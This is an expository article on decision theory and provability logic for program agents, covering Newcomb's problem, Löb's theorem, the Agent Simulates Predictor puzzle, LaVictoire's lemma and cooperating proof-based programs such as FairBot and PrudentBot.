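# How agents that assume their own soundness can be exploited in prediction games

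## Soundness, self-trust and games of prediction

In a prediction game, a player's payoff depends on what another party predicts that player will do. Philosophers have argued about such games since the 1960s. Since 2011, logicians and computer scientists have studied versions in which the players are computer programs that choose by proving theorems about what each action would lead to. Such a program has to rely on its own proofs, and some decision procedures build in that reliance by scoring each action by what would follow if the reasoning behind it were sound. When another party can predict the agent, that assumption can make a losing action look like the best one.

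The first puzzle in this line, Agent Simulates Predictor, is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will predict.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised what is now called Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

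| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two standard principles of choice conflict here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Two-boxing dominates because it pays $1,000 more whichever column the agent is in. But one-boxing is strong evidence of being in the left-hand column, so an agent that weighs each outcome by its probability given the act will prefer to one-box. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected values for an agent that is 95% confident in the prediction. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy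 is above 50.05%.

That calculation is correct according to evidential decision theory. It is wrong according to causal decision theory, on which only an act's effects count, because the agent's choice cannot change whether the money is already in the box. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque box was full or empty. One-boxers reply that they leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the two-boxers never had a million on offer and could only choose between $1,000 and nothing. Philosophers have debated this for more than fifty years without settling it.

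### When the predictor is a program

Nozick asked readers to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's predictions. When the agent is a program, the predictor can be another program that takes the agent's source code and forecasts its output. It might run the code or search for a proof that the code returns one answer rather than the other.

Take a deterministic agent A and a predictor P, and write [X] for 1 if X is true and 0 otherwise. Then the agent's payoff in Newcomb's problem is

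U = 1,000,000 × [P forecasts one-boxing] + 1,000 × [A two-boxes].

P's forecast depends on A's code, so the code affects both terms. A causal theorist evaluates the act by holding the first term fixed and varying the second. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object to this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). If the predictor is perfect, a world in which A two-boxes and P forecasts one-boxing is logically impossible, even though no causal link connects the choice to the forecast. They add that the predictor need not be perfect, since an agent whose programmers can predict it with 90% accuracy already faces a Newcomb-type problem.

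Newcomb's problem is *asymmetric* because only one side adapts to a prediction of the other. The predictor fills the boxes based on what it predicts the agent will do, and the agent then chooses. In a *symmetric* game, both sides adapt. The usual example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Prediction could become circular here, since each program's move depends on a prediction of the other's. Work from 2014 onwards found programs that avoid this circularity by acting on proofs about each other.

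An agent is *exploitable* if another party can use knowledge of how it decides to cause it a predictable loss. Soares and Fallenstein argue against evidential decision theory with an example in which an agent with large investments gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can find out whether the scandal is real. The researcher asks the agent for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse, and otherwise sends nothing. Once the message arrives, the agent expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, because refusing would be evidence that the scandal is real. The evidential agent therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and the researcher can collect in the 99.6% of cases where there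 is none.

Agents that follow causal decision theory can be exploited in a similar way. This time the researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases it only when confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying costs the causal agent less than refusing, so it pays. The researcher can see this in the agent's code and therefore releases the virus. An agent that would refuse no matter what never faces the demand, because the researcher would not expect to be paid.

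This is why *precommitment* is attractive. An agent that precommits fixes an action or a rule before further reasoning, so that later reasoning cannot change it. Even firm two-boxers grant this some value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, although one-boxing itself remains irrational when the time comes. In a further variant that Soares and Fallenstein describe, however, the researcher copied the agent's source code before the agent could commit. A causal reasoner then sees no point in committing, because its decision now cannot causally affect what the researcher deduces from the old copy.

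### What a theory can prove about itself

Defining precisely what makes a program's reasoning sound requires some logic. A *theory* here is a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. A *proof* is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A machine can check whether a sequence is a proof.

Two theories recur in this subject, Peano Arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA has a few axioms about successor, addition and multiplication of whole numbers, plus the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every whole number. ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, is much stronger and suffices for all ordinary mathematics. Both can express statements about programs, because numbers can encode source code and the steps of a computation. If a program halts with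 a certain output, PA can prove that it does.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the whole numbers. A sound theory must be consistent, since contradictions are not true, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

Numbers can encode proofs as well as programs, so a theory such as PA can express claims about its own proofs. If □P stands for the arithmetical sentence "P is provable in this theory", then "not □(0 = 1)" expresses the theory's consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that *no consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.* PA and ZFC both contain enough. The theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading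 more into it. The theorem leaves open whether people can establish the theory's consistency by some other convincing argument. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

The theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, even though the axiom is false. An agent reasoning in this theory would never derive a contradiction but would still hold false beliefs.

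Martin Löb proved the companion result, Löb's theorem, in 1955. If a theory proves "if P is provable, then P" (in symbols, □P → P), it already proves P. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI Safety* that the hypothesis concerns what the theory proves about itself, not what anyone believes about the theory from outside.

Löb's proof resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then by what it claims, Santa Claus exists. This conditional is exactly what the sentence asserts, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces truth with provability, and the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lay it out line by line. Gödel's methods supply a sentence S that the theory proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, the theory also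 proves that S is provable, since it can verify the proof, and so it proves P. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P. By hypothesis it proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. It therefore proves S, and so □S, and so P.

One might have hoped for a theory that fully trusts itself, in that it proves □P → P for every P. Such a theory is inconsistent:

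1. By assumption, the theory proves □P → P for every P, including the case where P is "0 = 1".
2. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves 0 = 1.
3. It also proves that 0 ≠ 1, which is a contradiction.

This argument does not apply to trust in a *different* theory. Someone who believes ZFC is sound can add the axiom "ZFC is consistent" and get a stronger theory, which is sound if ZFC is. The stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency either, but one can add a further axiom for that, and so on. Each theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the earlier ones, but not its own. The same pattern holds if one adds full soundness instead of consistency, with an axiom "if ZFC proves P, then P" for each P.

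### Where the assumption of soundness enters

Arguments about these agents use the word "sound" in three ways, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Sometimes an outside observer knows that an agent is sound. A mathematician who assumes that PA is sound can derive guarantees about a program that searches for PA proofs. Levine does this for a program that cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If everything PA proves about the outputs of programs is true, this program never cooperates with a defector. The program itself doesn't use this assumption, since it just searches for the proof and acts on the result.

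Soundness can also be an axiom that the agent uses. It may reason "PA proves that this action pays $1,000,000, and what PA proves is true, so the action pays $1,000,000". This is harmless if the agent reasons in a theory stronger than PA. But if the axiom covers the whole theory the agent reasons in, including the axiom itself, Löb's theorem implies that the theory is inconsistent. This causes difficulty for an agent that must prove its future self will act well before leaving that self in charge. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be highly confident, but not certain, that its own reasoning is sound.

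Finally, soundness can be a condition in the agent's expected-utility calculation. The ordinary evidential rule scores an action a by

E[U | a],

the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability given that the agent does a. An agent that *conditions on its own soundness* uses instead

E[U | a, my reasoning is sound].

Here the agent need not believe that its reasoning is sound. It scores every action as if this were so. Writing s for "my reasoning is sound", the laws of probability connect the two scores:

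E[U | a] = Pr(s | a) × E[U | a, s] + Pr(not s | a) × E[U | a, not s].

The conditioned rule keeps only E[U | a, s], so it ignores the case where the agent's reasoning is unsound. Suppose an agent has proved some claim and someone offers it a bet that pays $10 if the claim is true and costs $100 if it is false. The agent is 90% confident that its reasoning is sound, and we assume for simplicity that the claim is false if the reasoning is unsound. The ordinary score of betting is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so an agent using that score declines. The conditioned score is +10, so an agent using it accepts, and the score would still be +10 if the agent's confidence fell to 20%.

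Putting s in a form an agent can compute with takes some care, because by Tarski's theorem a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. No single sentence in that language can therefore express "everything this theory proves is true". The theory can express the schema □P → P, one sentence for each P, or soundness for a restricted class of statements. A formal agent therefore has to condition on something narrower than full soundness, such as the instances of the schema that concern its actions and payoffs.

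The other half of the condition, "I do a", also causes trouble. A conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero, and a deterministic agent that knows its own code well enough assigns probability zero to every action except the one it will take. Demski and colleagues avoid this by keeping the agent uncertain about its own policy when it does the calculation, but this does not remove every difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays disturbed its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it concludes that it has malfunctioned and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so the best action can score worse. Because an action can be evidence about the state of the agent's reasoning, Pr(s | a) in the formula above may differ from one action to the next.

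## 2011 to 2015: the stronger reasoner that loses to its predictor

The earliest puzzles in this line involve no probabilities, and their agents assume their own soundness by acting on what they prove. Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, noticed that more computing power can make such an agent worse off. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it on the forum LessWrong, included Drescher's puzzle in a list of open problems when a reader asked what was left to solve (cousin_it 2010, *Another attempt to explain UDT*). In May 2011, Slepnev posted a formal version under the name Agent Simulates Predictor.

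### How simulating the predictor costs the agent a million dollars

Drescher posed the puzzle as a challenge to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy (a rule for what to do after each possible observation) as if it had not yet observed anything. It also counts as a consequence of a policy whatever would follow logically from its program returning that policy, including the conclusions of anyone who studies the program. It one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because a predictor that runs the same program gets the same answer.

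In Drescher's version the predictor does not run the agent. It has only a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much computing power the agent has. The agent, on the other hand, can simulate the predictor in full. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out what it forecast.
2. That forecast now has probability 1, and it keeps probability 1 whichever action the agent conditions on.
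3. With the forecast fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the agent two-boxes.
4. Steps 1 to 3 come out the same whatever the forecast is. The predictor can follow them without simulating anything, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. Its simulation and the forecast were both accurate. It would have received $1,000,000 if it had followed a decision theory that one-boxes here, provided the predictor could work out that it would one-box.

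Simulating the predictor is much like looking into the box. UDT can one-box even when the box is transparent and the money is visible, because it chooses its policy before it looks. A reader of Slepnev's list asked why the same policy would not work here. A UDT agent ignores its observations when it picks a policy, but not its calculations. In Wei Dai's words, UDT is not "logically updateless". Once the agent has computed the forecast, it treats the forecast as a fact of arithmetic that no policy it could adopt seems to affect.

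### An agent that acts on proofs

Turning this into a theorem requires a precisely defined agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe the usual one, proof-based UDT. It has a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a set of policies. Starting with the best outcome, it checks each policy in turn to see whether PA proves "if the agent's program returns this policy, the outcome is this one". It returns the first policy with such a proof. If no policy has one, it moves on to the next outcome, and if it runs out of outcomes, it returns a default policy.

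They run it on the blackmail case in which the researcher copied the agent's code before the agent could commit. The agent can lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million. PA proves that refusing leads to no loss, because the copy would refuse too and the researcher would never release the virus. It does not prove this for paying, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed. So the agent refuses, whereas a causal reasoner pays.

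The weakness comes from how formal logic treats "if". The statement "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a theory that proves the agent will not take some action also proves that the action leads to every outcome on the list. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always returns Low, in an environment where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med. It therefore proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3", and the search may pick Med as the program's best option.

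When the agent is reasoning about its own program, this cannot happen as long as PA is consistent. Suppose PA proved that the agent will not take some action. PA would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take it. PA could also prove that the agent takes it, which is a contradiction. PA therefore cannot rule out any of the agent's actions. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

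Taken literally, the procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether an unbounded search will ever succeed. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they mean the procedure as a definition of the best choice, not as something to run.

### LaVictoire's lemma

By May 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire had written out two versions of the puzzle for agents of this kind. In each, one party has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. Write A() = 1 for "the agent one-boxes", A() = 2 for "the agent two-boxes" and U for the agent's payoff. Both versions rest on one lemma:

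*Suppose A() always returns 1 or 2, and ZFC has a proof of length about log N that A() returns within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of length about log N that A() = 1 if and only if PA proves "A() = 1".*

The length is about log N because the proof has to include the number N, which takes about log N digits to write. The two directions of the "if and only if" have quite different proofs.

- If PA proves "A() = 1", then A() = 1. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and this is one instance of that soundness.
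- If A() = 1, then PA proves "A() = 1". The program stops within N steps, so PA can go through its run one step at a time and confirm the output. ZFC does not have to write out this long PA proof. It only has to prove that one exists, which takes a few lines.

LaVictoire put the length of the PA proof at some constant times N steps. The proof is probably longer than that when counted in symbols, since the program's memory may hold about N symbols after N steps, and the obvious proof copies out the memory at every step. This doesn't affect his results, because whichever party searches for proofs in PA has no limit on their length.

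Only the first direction requires trust in PA, and it requires less than full soundness. A() halts, so PA proves its true output. If PA also proved the wrong output, it would be inconsistent. It is therefore enough for the agent to be able to prove that PA is consistent.

### Case 1: the agent can vouch for the predictor's theory

Here the predictor works in PA. It searches all PA proofs for one that settles which action the agent takes, stops at the first it finds, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. If there were no such proof, it would leave the box empty.

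The agent works in ZFC and considers only proofs of length at most N. It goes through them four times, looking for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and two-boxes if it finds none.

LaVictoire shows that for large enough N the agent one-boxes and finds the box full. ZFC proves that one-boxing pays a million like this:

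1. Suppose A() = 1. By the lemma, PA proves "A() = 1".
2. PA is sound, so it does not also prove "A() = 2".
3. The predictor therefore finds a proof of one-boxing and none of two-boxing. It fills the box, and U = 1,000,000.

Similarly, if A() = 2, then by soundness PA does not prove "A() = 1", so the box is empty and U = 1,000. Both arguments are about log N long, well within the agent's limit when N is large.

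We still need to check that the agent doesn't act on another proof before it reaches the proof about the million. Suppose it found a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. It would two-box, and ZFC could verify the run and prove A() = 2, and hence U = 1,001,000. But ZFC also proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, so ZFC would be inconsistent. We assume from outside that ZFC is consistent, so no such proof exists. The same argument rules out a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 and a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent therefore one-boxes. Since its run is finite, PA proves that it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

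### Case 2: the theories change places

Now the predictor, Ω(), searches ZFC proofs of length at most N, and the agent searches all PA proofs. The rest of the setup is unchanged. The output Ω() = 1 is a prediction of one-boxing, and Ω() = 2 is a prediction of two-boxing.

Because Ω() is a bounded search, the lemma applies to it as well. Whatever the forecast is, PA proves that this is the forecast. ZFC can then reason about the agent by considering each possible forecast:

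- Suppose Ω() = 1, so the box is full. PA proves that it is, and so proves "if A() = 2, then U = 1,001,000". It has no such proof for one-boxing, and the agent two-boxes.
- Suppose Ω() = 2, so the box is empty. PA proves "if A() = 2, then U = 1,000". It cannot prove that either action pays more, since the agent would act on that proof and, PA being sound, would have to collect money that is not there. Again the agent two-boxes.

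So ZFC proves A() = 2, and the proof is short enough for the predictor to find. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. This argument makes each step of Drescher's informal argument exact. Slepnev's 2011 formal version was already close to it. His agent finds proofs that two-boxing yields $1,000 and that one-boxing yields $0, and both statements are true because the agent two-boxes.

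| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Agent's theory proves the predictor's theory consistent | yes | no |
| Agent takes | opaque box only | both boxes |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

### The missing step

In step 2 of the argument in case 1, the agent relies on the predictor's theory. Without this step, PA might prove both "A() = 1" and "A() = 2", and the predictor might find the wrong proof first, so one-boxing would guarantee nothing. ZFC can prove this step because it proves that PA is sound.

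In case 2 the agent would need a proof in PA that ZFC is consistent, and no such proof is available. ZFC proves everything about numbers that PA proves, so if PA proved ZFC consistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would then be inconsistent. Assuming that its own reasoning is sound, as agents in later work do, would not help the agent, because that reasoning takes place in PA and the missing premise is about ZFC. The agent can therefore check in PA, line by line, that the predictor has found a ZFC proof of "A() = 2", but it cannot conclude that A() = 2. By Benson-Tilsen's argument it should not be able to, since an agent that could prove it was going to two-box could also prove that one-boxing yields any payoff at all.

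The agent in case 2 may be right to take both boxes. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the predictor is reliable. This agent does not know that, because it cannot rule out that ZFC is inconsistent, which would make the forecast worthless. It has calculated that the box is empty, and it has no reason to connect the forecast with its own choice.

The reply to this defence is that PA's conclusions are still lopsided, because PA proves "if A() = 1, then U = 0" but not "if A() = 1, then U = 1,000,000". If PA could draw on the soundness of ZFC, it would prove that the agent two-boxes, and both statements would follow trivially from the false assumption that it one-boxes. If PA could not work out the forecast, it would presumably prove neither. Instead, the agent knows what the forecast is but not that the forecast is right, which makes one-boxing look worthless. The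 defence may excuse the agent's choice, but the agent still gets only $1,000.

The two cases do not isolate trust as the cause, however, because the length limit changes along with the theories. In case 2 the agent also has more computing power than the predictor. In the discussion of his 2010 list, Slepnev attributed the problem to computing power. To one-box, the agent would have to prove that one-boxing leads the predictor to forecast one-boxing. A limited predictor can follow only short reasoning, and the agent does not "know", while searching for its proof, that it will use only a small part of its resources. Trust in ZFC would not remove that obstacle. Case 1 does establish that an agent can one-box for good reasons when it reasons in the stronger theory and the predictor in the weaker one. A 2017 proposal has the predictor deliberately restrict itself to a weaker theory.

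### The demand game

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent loses money but nobody gains by it. In a simple bargaining game, another player can profit from the same weakness. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, whose 2010 list includes it as "the stupid winner paradox", although Wei Dai believes he came up with it first.

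A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human does not know how UDT works in detail but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, since anything higher would pay nothing. The agent does write 1, and the human takes nine tenths of the money despite being the weaker reasoner. Writing 10 would be risky, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

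The agent is exploitable in the sense used here because the human gains by knowing how it decides. As cousin_it remarks, two agents of equal ability would presumably settle on $5 each, so this agent's skill at prediction costs it about $4.

A LessWrong post by Gram_Stone, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, limits the game to numbers from 0 to 3. The interesting choices are then a modest demand of 1 and a greedy demand of 2. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

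| | B demands 1 | B demands 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| A demands 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the small version, B's prediction need not be perfect for A to gain by being greedy. Suppose B foresees A's greedy demand with probability p and gives way, and otherwise makes a greedy demand too. A then gets 2p on average from a greedy demand and 1 for certain from a modest one, so A should be greedy whenever p is above one half.

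This game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma named in the post's title. Readers of the post pointed out that it is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other player does. Here the best response to a greedy demand is a modest one. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who plainly cannot swerve wins, and one reader noted that a rock on the accelerator would do as well as any driver.

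The payoffs would be the same if A wrote down its number, showed it to B and left the room, so some people saw the result as ordinary precommitment. But in this game A neither sends a signal nor binds itself to a choice. It only has to be easy to simulate, because B learns A's number by simulating it.

Others objected that A predicts B just as accurately as B predicts A, since A expects B to write 1 and B does. A's forecast, though, relies on a single general fact about B, so A does not need to simulate B, which it could not do anyway. Wei Dai reasons that whatever A decides, B will simulate it, update on the result and give the best response, so A should demand 9. B could escape by, say, always writing 5, but this only helps if A can tell that B is such a player, and A's whole advantage comes from not examining B that closely.

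### Is the puzzle fair?

Vladimir Nesov disputed that these puzzles reveal a fault in the agent. He argued under Slepnev's list that the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor is in effect "a rock", because its output does not depend on the agent's decision. The rock is marked "two-boxing" rather than "one-boxing" only by stipulation. On this view, an agent with a different algorithm would find a full box only because it would be facing a different problem, so its success would not show what the original agent should do when faced with the "two-boxing" rock. Nesov made the same argument about the demand game, where he treated the human as a rock marked "9".

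Drescher replied that the forecast is independent of the decision only in UDT's sense of "depend". The dispute is over whether that sense is the right one for making decisions, so appealing to UDT cannot settle it. Thirteen years later, Wei Dai rejected the comparison with a rock altogether, because the predictor reasons about the agent. The predictor concludes that a UDT agent with enough computing power will simulate it, update on the forecast and then prefer two boxes whatever the forecast was.

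LaVictoire's case 2 supports this, because Ω() computes its forecast by searching for proofs about the agent's code and would return a different forecast if that code were suitably different. Nesov is right that within PA the forecast is a constant, like the output of any program that halts. But the same is true of the predictor in ordinary Newcomb's problem, and few people who favour one-boxing would call that predictor a rock.

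Chris Leong raised a more careful version of the complaint in one of the posts gathered in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*. Nobody expects a decision theory to do well on every conceivable problem, since one could invent a problem that pays only agents that pick the alphabetically first option. A common test of fairness is that payoffs may depend on what an agent decides, or would decide, but not on how it reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem passes this test because the predictor responds only to the choice, but Agent Simulates Predictor seems to fail it. If two agents both one-box, one after a short argument that the predictor can follow and the other after a vast computation that it cannot, only the first finds the million.

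Slepnev was inclined to agree. He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which turned out to be essentially equivalent. All three describe idealised settings, such as programs with a halting oracle. None of them covers ordinary programs with limited resources, and Agent Simulates Predictor is a problem about limited resources.

Defenders of the puzzle answer that fairness is the wrong test, because the demand game captures something about real bargaining and an agent in such a situation gains nothing by calling it unfair. Nor has anyone shown that doing well here means doing badly elsewhere. If one theory handled these puzzles and another handled everything else, an agent could identify the kind of problem it faced and apply the right theory, and that combined procedure would itself be a decision theory. Leong's intuition was that there is a real trade-off, but neither side had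 a proof. The combined procedure doesn't settle the question, because an agent may already have computed the forecast by the time it identifies its problem.

The puzzle looks fairer when it is repeated over many rounds and the predictor learns from the agent's record, because its forecasts then come to depend on how the agent behaves rather than on the details of its code. Repetition also addresses a doubt about the single-round version, where it is unclear how a much weaker predictor could be reliable if the agent could simulate it and do the opposite. Over many rounds, the agent could observe whether the predictor tends to be right.

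A reader of the 2010 list suggested the most natural remedy, which was for the agent to choose not to simulate the predictor, knowing that the predictor would foresee this. Slepnev did not dispute that a person could reason this way. The difficulty was finding a general theory that would do so without special instructions, and the versions of UDT then available had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". Nesov later preferred a form of the puzzle in which the agent can choose whether to simulate the predictor and may ignore the result.

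## 2014 to 2026: programs that act on proofs about each other

In the puzzles so far, one party works out the other's move and responds to it. Two programs cannot both do this by running each other's code, because each simulated program would start a simulation of its own and neither run would end. They can use proofs instead, because it is possible to prove what a program does without running it.

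Since the 1980s, several authors have independently proposed the same program for a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. The program, later called CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it and leave that player with at most 1. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

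CliqueBot is fragile, however. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld explains to Daniel Filan that cooperation ends if one player's code has an extra space or writes the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate".

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Vladimir Slepnev found a more robust program and proved its main property in an unpublished draft. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named it FairBot and built a general theory around it. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. To avoid questions about running time, the paper lets the search cover every PA proof and represents each program as a formula of arithmetic. A program cooperates if its formula is true and defects if it is false, so it always has a definite move.

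Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious from their definition, which seems consistent with both cooperating because proofs of cooperation exist, or both defecting because none do. For the proof, let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □ means "PA proves".

1. PA can read off from the code of FairBot 2 that □A → B, and from the code of FairBot 1 that □B → A.
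2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both programs then cooperate.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Step 3 has the form "if P is provable, then P", which no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove for every P. Here PA proves it for a single sentence because of what the programs do with a proof, without assuming that PA is sound. So neither FairBot has to assume its own soundness, unlike the players in later work that condition on their own soundness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) similarly points out that provability logic, the formal study of □, can include Löb's theorem without contradiction because it does not assume that whatever is provable is true.

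The derivation doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do FairBots that search for proofs in different theories, as long as both theories include a common theory in which the argument works. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two theories can even be incompatible. A FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent".

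### Why soundness protects FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate too. So if PA is sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. Whoever analyses the game assumes that PA is sound, but FairBot never uses that assumption.

This also makes two FairBots a program equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 instead of 2, because FairBot defects too.

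The FairBot with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" can be exploited because its theory is unsound, even though the theory is consistent if PA is. Suppose its opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. The opponent defects, but the FairBot's theory proves that it cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0. As in LaVictoire's lemma, consistency is enough to prevent this when the opponent always halts with an answer.

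A causal decision theorist might still object to FairBot's choice. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, the mathematician Andrew Critch (2016) imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms that print their moves at the same moment. Neither move can affect the other, so it seems that either FairBot could gain by printing "defect" instead. Critch replies that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it. A program that would defect at the last moment has different code, and FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates.

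### PrudentBot and one more level of trust

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker, but doesn't. One can assign payoffs that make this a Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

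They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent". The DefectBot check needs this stronger theory to show that a program like FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot defects. PA can formalize this argument but cannot prove the premise that PA is consistent, which PA+1 has as an axiom.

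If PrudentBot made both checks in PA, it would fail to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would defect against its own copy for the same reason. When PrudentBot instead uses PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, PA can verify that FairBot passes this check. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, so the derivation for two FairBots also applies here. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left.

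| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The extra trust is modest because PA+1 assumes the consistency of PA, not its own, so Gödel's theorem does not make it inconsistent. PrudentBot's protection against exploitation does not depend on the new axiom, because it never cooperates without a PA proof that the opponent cooperates. The DefectBot check can therefore use PA+2, PA+3 and so on, where each theory adds the consistency of the one before. This lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

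Barasz and colleagues prove that a program cannot do as well by looking only at how the opponent treats it, and not at how the opponent treats DefectBot. If PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates in return. PA therefore proves the same thing about FairBot's move as about CooperateBot's, so the program has to cooperate with both.

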